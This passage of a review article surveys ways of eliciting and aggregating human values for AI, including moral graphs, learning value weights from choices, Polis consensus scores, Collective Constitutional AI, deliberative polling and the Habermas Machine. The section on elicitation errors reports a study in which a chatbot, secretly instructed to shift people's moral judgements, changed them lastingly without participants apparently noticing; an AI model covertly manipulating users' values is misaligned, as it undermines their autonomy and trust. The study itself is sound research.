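To choose the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly. Suppose many people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A. D then gets credit for A's support, even though nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring experts' values to the top without anyone having to decide who the experts were. The abortion question gave some evidence that it did. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among people who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking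 as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. However, this is one value in one scenario, and it came up in only 22 per cent of the 60 relevant interviews.

In the religious part of the graph, where the woman's card ended up, the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as progress away from ideology. But the woman started from the belief that abortion kills a child. The record no longer contains that belief, which is what she and a pro-choice neighbour would most need to talk about.

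### What the trial measured

In total, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card, and the median time to complete the process was 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. In the survey, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. Participants also saw their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. The method did better on the survey questions than two exercises the researchers ran with Polis, a vote-mapping tool.

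In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues also cite the 89 per cent as the share of people whose value lost but who endorsed the winning value over their own. But the question they describe in the main text was only about fairness, and people can think they lost fairly without changing their minds.

About 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The trial measured endorsement and attitudes but not cooperation, since participants didn't have to give anything up for each other or make joint decisions. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, describes a test on coordination problems between several agents as still looking for funding.

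The trial may also have made agreement easier to find, for two reasons. The researchers left a conflict between two values out of the graph when the process couldn't resolve it, which happened about 4 per cent of the time. And the question was how a chatbot should talk to a girl in distress rather than what the law should be. People who would vote on opposite sides of an abortion referendum may well agree that she needs kindness.

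Participants approved values from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and values from the other scenarios 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards apply to new situations. But it could also mean that many cards were broad enough to suit almost any situation, which is their criticism of free text.

### Learning values from choices

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's values from what they do rather than from what they tell an interviewer about themselves. The method is meant for value-aware agents that reach agreements on people's behalf. It represents each person's value system as a set of weights, one for each value.

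People must first name the values that matter in some area of life. The program then uses preference-based reinforcement learning to learn what each name means in that area. Experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time and rate how much better one is than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means equally good. The program looks for scores that would produce those ratings. If two options score *a* and *b*, the rating for the first should be e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*).

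In one example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the highway. The city route is a little quicker but wastes fuel in traffic.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

With these scores, the expert's answer for the city route would be 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. The program needs the size of the differences as well as their direction, because a large gain on one value can outweigh a small loss on another. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, even though the city route is more efficient.

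The program then works backwards from a person's choices to their weights, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This one trip shows only that the driver gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. Other trips would narrow the range. The program tries a set of weights, calculates how a driver with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights until the simulated driver uses each road about as often as the real one.

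Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. They made the second task easier by giving the program each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its choices. In a simulated fire, where the agents weighed professional caution against saving people no matter what, the program recovered the weights almost exactly. It recovered them less accurately for simulated drivers on a model of part of Shanghai's road network.

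| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The learned weights still correctly predicted this driver's preference between two random routes 95 per cent of the time. Fast roads in the model also tend to save fuel, so drivers who care about fuel often choose the same routes as drivers who care about time.

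The error hardly matters for predicting trips, but it matters a great deal for finding shared values, because the program would conclude that this driver cares about sustainability when he doesn't. An environmentalist's agent might then propose a deal based on that supposed concern, and nobody would notice the mistake until the fastest road was also the one that burned the most fuel.

The method also assumes that everybody means the same thing by each value, that values drive people's choices except in ties, and that people combine values as a fixed weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the first assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and they have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach by grouping agents with similar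 weights, which comes closer to identifying who shares which values. But it still assumes a single meaning for each value, and its tests are also synthetic.

### Errors of elicitation

An interviewer can lead the respondent. The woman in the abortion interview gave her qualified approval after the chatbot had asked her about the card three times. A chatbot may also change what people think. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed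 after neutral conversations.

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat a survey. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the changes. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but they infer this from participants rating the two chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing. A chatbot interviewer with no instructions to persuade would presumably have a smaller effect, but it might still have one, since a chatbot can sway people without giving any reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found this with advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five.

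In Moral Graph Elicitation, GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and its instructions were to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Researchers could check this by writing an equally convincing story in the opposite direction for every pair of values and seeing whether people still preferred the same value.

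Abstract words can hide disagreement. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes two people who appeal to the same value but disagree about a polluting factory. One defends it because it brings jobs to the community, and the other opposes it because the pollution harms the community. McKinlay and colleagues see a similar problem in AI guidelines, which often name values so generally that developers have to interpret them and may do so inconsistently.

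Values cards are meant to keep people from using the same word for different values without noticing. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" could become three cards, one about matching claims to the evidence, one about making sure the other person understands, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. But people will share fewer values when the cards draw finer distinctions. A researcher can find almost any amount of common ground by choosing how broadly to define each value, so a count of shared values means little unless people also agree about particular cases.

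Finally, what people value in one situation may be a poor guide to what they value in another. Tzeng and Dignum imagine an employee who cares about transparency but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. A program that used only data from the negotiation would misjudge her values. Similarly, a driver may put speed first on the highway and clean air first near homes, and a single set of weights would not capture this difference. A moral graph partly addresses the problem because each arrow applies to a particular kind of situation.

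People's answers can also change when the situation stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a case, people almost never changed their answers. In controversial cases, they changed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

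Suppose two people lean the same way on a controversial case and each gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. If a researcher asks each of them once, they will appear to disagree about one time in four.

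## Mapping votes to find statements that all groups accept

An interview can record what Maria or Tom looks for in a park, but the council would still have to compare hundreds of records to find out what residents agree on. Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, takes each person less effort. Residents vote on short statements that other residents wrote. The program then finds groups of people who vote alike and identifies the statements that every group tends to support.

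### How Polis works

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure, which they helped to develop.

1. The organiser writes a question, such as "What should our park be like?", and some seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. Moderators may screen new statements before others see them.
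3. The program records each agree as +1, each disagree as −1 and each pass as 0, in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some statements, so it fills each gap with that statement's average vote. It leaves out people with fewer than seven votes.
4. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
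5. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.
6. The organiser sees the groups, the statements that set each one apart, and the statements that all of them tend to support. Participants can see these too if the organiser turns the display on.

Polis ranks statements by common support using a group-informed consensus score. It estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates. The estimate for each group is (1 + agrees)/(2 + votes). The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and they make little difference once many people have. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

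Suppose Polis splits 1,000 residents into groups of 900 and 100, and most people in the smaller group own dogs. Everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | All residents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban dogs from the park | 95% agree | 10% agree | 86.5% agree | 0.10 |
| Put in more litter bins | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% agree | 0.56 |

The dog ban scores 856/902 × 11/102, or about 0.10, and the bins score 676/902 × 76/102, or about 0.56. A simple count of votes would put the dog ban first. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says the rule is meant to protect against a "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement from scoring highly if its members are united against it.

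But this protects the small group only if the program puts it in its own cluster. Suppose residents were more divided over sport than over dogs, and the program split them into two halves with 50 dog owners in each. With the same votes on the two statements, the dog ban would score about 0.75, higher than the statement about bins. The score also depends on the number of groups, so a statement with 75 per cent support in every group scores 0.56 if there are two groups and 0.24 if there are five.

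The groups are also less reliable than they look on the map. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched Polis's number in 70 of 112 conversations. Polis reported exactly two groups in about three-quarters of conversations, but it always divides participants into at least two, so this is weak evidence that they formed two camps.

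### Other rules for finding agreement across a divide

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying the groups' approval rates can favour uneven support. For example, two statements could each have 60 supporters across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. A statement supported by 60 per cent of each group scores 0.36, ignoring the added 1 and 2. A statement supported by everyone in the small group but only 30 people in the large one scores 0.43.

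Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which is 0.60 for the first statement and 0.43 for the second. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) compares this rule to theories of justice that judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

Both platforms rely on a single division of the participants, but Blair and colleagues suggest using many. Every statement splits the participants into those who agreed with it and those who didn't, and a good bridging statement should have support on both sides of most of these splits. Dog owners would then count whenever a statement about dogs divided people, even if they never formed their own cluster. In tests on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, missing votes changed statements' scores under this method less than under Polis's.

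Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, applies a related idea. Gelauff points out that users write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful, rather than answering questions. The system places raters on a scale based on their ratings, then separates each note's ratings into a part that depends on the raters' positions and a part that doesn't. It shows notes that do well on the second part, which in practice are notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

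In a simplified version, suppose nine raters in ten are at +1 on the scale and the rest are at −1. If everyone at +1 finds a note helpful and everyone at −1 finds it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9. But the formula 0.5 + 0.5 × position fits the ratings exactly, so the part that doesn't depend on position is only 0.5. For a note that three-quarters of each side find helpful, that part is 0.75, so it ranks higher.

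Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, rather than a single statement that everyone accepts. A language model writes candidate statements based on what participants have said and estimates how far each person would agree with them. A voting rule then picks the set. If the council wanted ten statements from 1,000 residents, each would represent about 100 people, so 100 dog owners with the same view could expect one of the ten. The set can give a fair picture of opinion, but its statements may contradict each other, so the method would be more useful for learning what residents think than for finding what they share.

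### Taiwan and Finland

Polis's best-known use was in Taiwan in 2015. Volunteer programmers had helped create vTaiwan, a public consultation process, and used it to ask how the country should regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, including Uber drivers, taxi drivers and passengers. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. Small and colleagues report that the participants formed one group in favour of Uber and one against, but both groups supported fair regulation, passenger safety and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve.

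Both groups wanted fair regulation, but this agreement settled little because they disagreed about whether Uber already faced enough of it, which was a large part of the dispute. The agreement on insurance was more useful because insurance is a specific thing that drivers would have to pay for.

Small and colleagues write that Polis has directly affected legislation, and describe vTaiwan as the most consequential government use of it. But the conflict over Uber continued after the vTaiwan consultation. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017 after heavy fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

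Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra, ran a national consultation on the country's future in September and October 2023, and about 18,000 people took part. According to Sitra's *What do you think Finland?*, the fund planned to send the comments to the relevant ministries, but this didn't commit any ministry to act on them.

In September 2025, Sitra used Voxit, a Finnish version of Polis, for another consultation, this time on the use of AI in public services. In *What do you think about AI, Finland?* (2026), Sitra reports that 6,429 people took part. Voxit placed 868 of them in an "AI-positive" group and 3,799 in an "AI-cautious" group. Two of the statements had almost the same overall support but very different consensus scores. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages that Sitra published for each group.

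| Statement | AI-positive | AI-cautious | Both together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer European language models to Chinese and US ones | 78% agree | 75% agree | 76% agree | 0.58 |
| AI must not decide matters of livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% agree | 90% agree | 77% agree | 0.40 |

A data analyst who studied the same discussion found three groups instead of two. The analyst counted 38 per cent of respondents as optimists about AI, but only 19 per cent of the people the platform grouped were in its AI-positive camp.

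Sitra and the consultancy Reaktor used the results to write a rulebook for AI in public services. According to Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent*, the rulebook could be used in the future to train language models.

### Training a language model on the results

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had already trained a model on principles from a public vote. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model compares possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices shape its behaviour. Huang and colleagues replaced Anthropic's list with the public's.

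The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that was representative of the population in age, gender, income and geography, except that it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants started with 21 seed statements and had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant material.

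The researchers then added statements in order of consensus score, from the highest down, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was a score of 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

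Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine areas, including disability. The models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. According to the paper's abstract, they were also equivalent on harmlessness, but raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution. The gap was only just statistically significant and corresponds to being preferred in about 53 per cent of comparisons.

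The public's votes therefore changed the model's behaviour, but the experiment can't show which principles reduced the bias. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. The public model's answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

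Participants also approved the principles one at a time. They didn't decide what the model should do when two conflict, for instance when an objective answer would not be friendly. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model.

### Which statements win

A consensus score favours statements that are hard to reject. In the Finnish consultation on AI, the most popular statement, with 97 per cent agreement, was that under-18s should also learn to search for information without AI. Polis doesn't record how much a statement matters to each participant, so a mild preference that everybody shares can score higher than a proposal that most people care about deeply and a few oppose. Small and colleagues wanted to let participants mark statements as important to them.

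The order in which Polis shows statements may make this worse. Polis gives priority to statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone accepted has 121 times the priority of one everyone rejected, if both separate the groups equally well. But people can also agree in rejecting a statement. In Finland, 92 per cent disagreed that political decision-makers know enough about AI. That statement gets a very low consensus score, though its opposite would probably have got a very high one.

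Organisers start with a median of 23 seed statements, and their choice of seeds influences the result. Saloranta, Hantula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Effective use of the Voxit platform to support decision-making* that seeds affect the direction and tone of a discussion. But seeds don't seem to be the main source of bland agreement. In Gelauff's data, 29 per cent of votes on opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17 per cent of votes on participants' own statements.

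Moderation may matter more. The Finnish organisers accepted 171 of more than 560 statements from citizens. Many of the others were duplicates, but the moderators also rejected statements about AI's wider effects on society to keep the focus on public services. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution alone would not enable the model to do so. Both decisions are defensible, but they mean each final list shows what people agreed on within limits others had set.

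Participants in open consultations also select themselves, so "all groups" means all groups among the people who took part. Sitra sent letters to 10,000 randomly chosen Finns, but it also recruited through advertising, events and social media, and a relatively high share of participants had a higher education. Recruiting a representative sample, as Huang and colleagues did, greatly reduces this problem.

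Votes, like rankings, leave out people's reasons. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap in Polis and Remesh. Maria and Tom might both vote for a fence in the park, Maria to keep her children in the playground and Tom to keep them out of his quiet corner. Their votes would not show that they disagree about where to put it. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, tries to use more of people's reasons by writing new statements based on their written opinions.

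### After the vote

Many participants may never learn what they had in common unless the organiser publicises the results. In Gelauff's data, the median first visit lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5 per cent of participants were recorded as returning, though the software may have counted some returning visitors as new. People who vote early and don't return can't see the final groups on Polis. Small and colleagues designed the live display hoping that seeing common ground would help people resolve deadlocks, but they wrote in 2021 that no study had examined exactly how the display affects behaviour in a conversation.

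Governments can also ignore the results. Saloranta and colleagues advise organisers to find, before they start, a decision-maker who is committed to using the results, because token consultations damage trust. They give the example of Kouvola, a Finnish city where 644 residents discussed its future. Participants were unhappy with job prospects and opportunities for further education, and the city's new strategy included goals on jobs and skills. However, Saloranta and colleagues work for Sitra, which brought the platform to Finland, and the city might well have included these goals anyway.

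The projects in Taiwan, Finland and the United States recorded what people agreed with, but not whether anyone later gave something up for the other group. A randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff describes, also measured something closer to endorsement. People in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

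An experiment like the one in Riyadh could test for costly cooperation. For example, before any law required liability insurance, researchers could have told a random half of Taiwan's Uber drivers that both groups supported it, then counted how many drivers in each half bought it.

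## Deliberation and AI mediators

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which includes the exchange of reasons that Polis leaves out. It surveys a random sample of the public, has them hear and discuss the arguments, and then surveys them again.

### Deliberative polling

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure.

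1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the population and survey its opinions.
2. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance.
3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups. Moderators bring up arguments from both sides and keep their own opinions to themselves.
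4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group that didn't attend also answers it twice.

The groups never vote or try to reach a joint decision, which should reduce the pressure to conform. Citizens' assemblies, a related method, end with a recommendation from the whole group.

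In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 American voters to Dallas for an event called America in One Room. All but three completed it, and 844 people served as the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen the other, and most members of each party who took a side favoured the same side as their party's extreme.

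The average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers count 19 of these shifts as statistically significant, including one where the gap barely shrank but both parties ended up in favour. The control group hardly changed. These are the average ratings for four of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
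|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Pass a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

On the first three, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle, and the gap narrowed because one moved further. Many Republicans gave up hard-line positions on immigration, and many Democrats became less supportive of expensive economic programmes after talking about the national debt. The gap grew slightly on the Green New Deal. Most of this looks like people changing their minds, which creates new common ground. It is weaker evidence that they discovered values they already shared.

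Participants also felt warmer towards their opponents. On a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Again, the control group's ratings hardly moved. But agreeing to spend a weekend in Dallas takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the participants may have been more open to persuasion than the control group to begin with.

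The organisers have sometimes described the results more strongly than the original paper does. In Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy*, they write that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation, but the paper reports this only for people who had started at 0 or 10. Those people could move in only one direction, although they did move significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes.

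### What lasted

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months later. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
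| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had disappeared, and what remained was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for consulting the public, where the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. The fading matters more if the aim is an agreement that people will still support a year later.

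A year after the event, participants' voting intentions and actual votes did differ significantly from the control group's. The organisers write in Persuasion that participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held after deliberating, and that a 2021 event on climate and energy had a similar effect. Since those views had largely faded by the summer before the election, they can't easily explain the votes on their own. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to a lasting rise in political engagement. Voting takes some effort, but it didn't require these participants to give anything up for the other party.

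### The trilemma

A weekend in Dallas for 523 people can't be scaled up to consult a whole country. Fishkin describes a trilemma between political equality, where everyone's voice counts the same, mass participation, and real deliberation. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that existing methods tend to achieve two of the three. A referendum offers equality and mass participation, but voters may give the question little thought. An online forum can offer participation and deliberation, but organised groups and people with more time can dominate it. A deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation, but only to a few hundred people.

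AI could ease the trilemma by making deliberation cheaper, for example by automating the moderator. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections in six middle-income countries, where a Stanford platform ran video discussions among groups of eight to ten. The platform managed the speaker queue, nudged people who hadn't spoken, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. According to Tessler and colleagues, a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues found that participants on the same platform rated automated discussions about as highly as those with human moderators.

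AI can also help people word their messages. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation could use an assistant that suggested messages. The partners of those with the assistant reported better conversations. Both people became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, but neither changed their position on the policy they discussed.

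### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is designed for a more ambitious task, writing a statement that the whole group will endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It is a "caucus mediator", meaning it deals with each person privately and the participants never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* on groups of about five people, who spent around 15 minutes on each question.

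1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?", usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the statements that come out on top.
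5. Participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, repeating steps 2 to 4, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

With this method, Maria and Tom could each have explained where they wanted the fence and why, and the machine could have suggested a fence around the playground that also closes off Tom's corner.

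The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five residents rank three statements about dogs in the park. Two put a ban first, a rule requiring leads second and no restrictions last. Two rank them in the opposite order, and the fifth puts the leads rule first. Only one resident ranks the leads rule first, but it beats both a ban and no restrictions by three votes to two, so it wins. The Schulze method always picks a statement that beats every other one in this way.

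Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 votes to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B and wins, because its direct win over B has a strength of 7 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5.

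If the model writes ten nearly identical versions of a popular statement, the rule also keeps them from splitting the vote and letting a less popular statement win.

DeepMind trained both models on participants' responses from earlier rounds. The researchers also ran ablations, tests that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. According to the 2026 paper, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The training also mattered, because the machine runs on Chinchilla, an old and fairly small language model, yet performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had instructions but no special training for the task.

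### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 UK adults took part. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The comparison had no critique stage, and the human mediators weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants agreed with them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

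Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. According to the paper's summary, they also rated the machine higher for fairness, but the detailed results show no clear difference in their ratings of whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first draft between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everybody wrote critiques but some of the revised statements were not based on them. Groups preferred the statements that used the critiques.

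Groups also ended up less divided. Before and after the discussions, participants said how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers subtracted the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

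Reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to produce this effect. Division stayed the same in 75 groups that rated one another's opinions without mediation. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views in the group converged to a similar degree. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation itself, whether a person or an AI does it.

The first drafts gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the minority's share of the group, and the critiques raised that weight somewhat. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". With the line scaled so that the majority's opinions are at 0 and the minority's are at 1, the first drafts averaged 0.29, matching the minority's average share of 29 per cent, and the revised statements averaged 0.36. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on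 the line accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed in the survey.

The minority had more influence on the text than on people's views. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of cases and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The majority may have grown more often because it had better arguments, or because people dislike being outnumbered.

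Finally, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, without the usual expert testimony. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in a consistent direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements from the AI mediator had caused these shifts, though a test of this size could have missed a modest effect.

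All of these experiments measured endorsement and opinion, not cooperation. Participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement, and agreeing didn't commit them to anything. Tessler and colleagues also point out that people may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. Participants did report in the survey whether they personally agreed, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

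### Is it deliberation?

Several critics object to calling this deliberation. The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. In his view, disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, so a process that avoids them loses much of what makes deliberation worthwhile. He also points out that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. The machine might have found wording that everyone could accept while leaving the underlying conflict unchanged.

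In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025) makes the related argument that the machine's design puts too much weight on agreement, confines participation to a private space, and leaves people only the secondary role of supplying opinions and rating the results.

A third critic, Volpe, thinks the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas treated some consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, but didn't say that deliberation should aim at consensus. Volpe also stresses people's autonomy in communicating, which Zaghouani takes to mean that participants must be able to challenge how a system represents them.

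Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper cites Sætra and answers much of what the other two say, without discussing their articles. They mainly reply that "common ground" need not mean agreement on the issue. The phrase comes from linguistics, where it refers to what people accept for the purposes of a conversation. A statement could describe where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and this could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject.

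The paper concedes that caucus mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that a lack of trust could undermine a policy everyone supports in principle. But it says that how much personal contact matters for reaching and keeping agreements is an open empirical question. It also notes that face-to-face deliberation leaves out nearly everyone a decision affects. A thousand residents could instead deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Nobody has shown that this works, and the paper warns that statements for very large groups could become bland.

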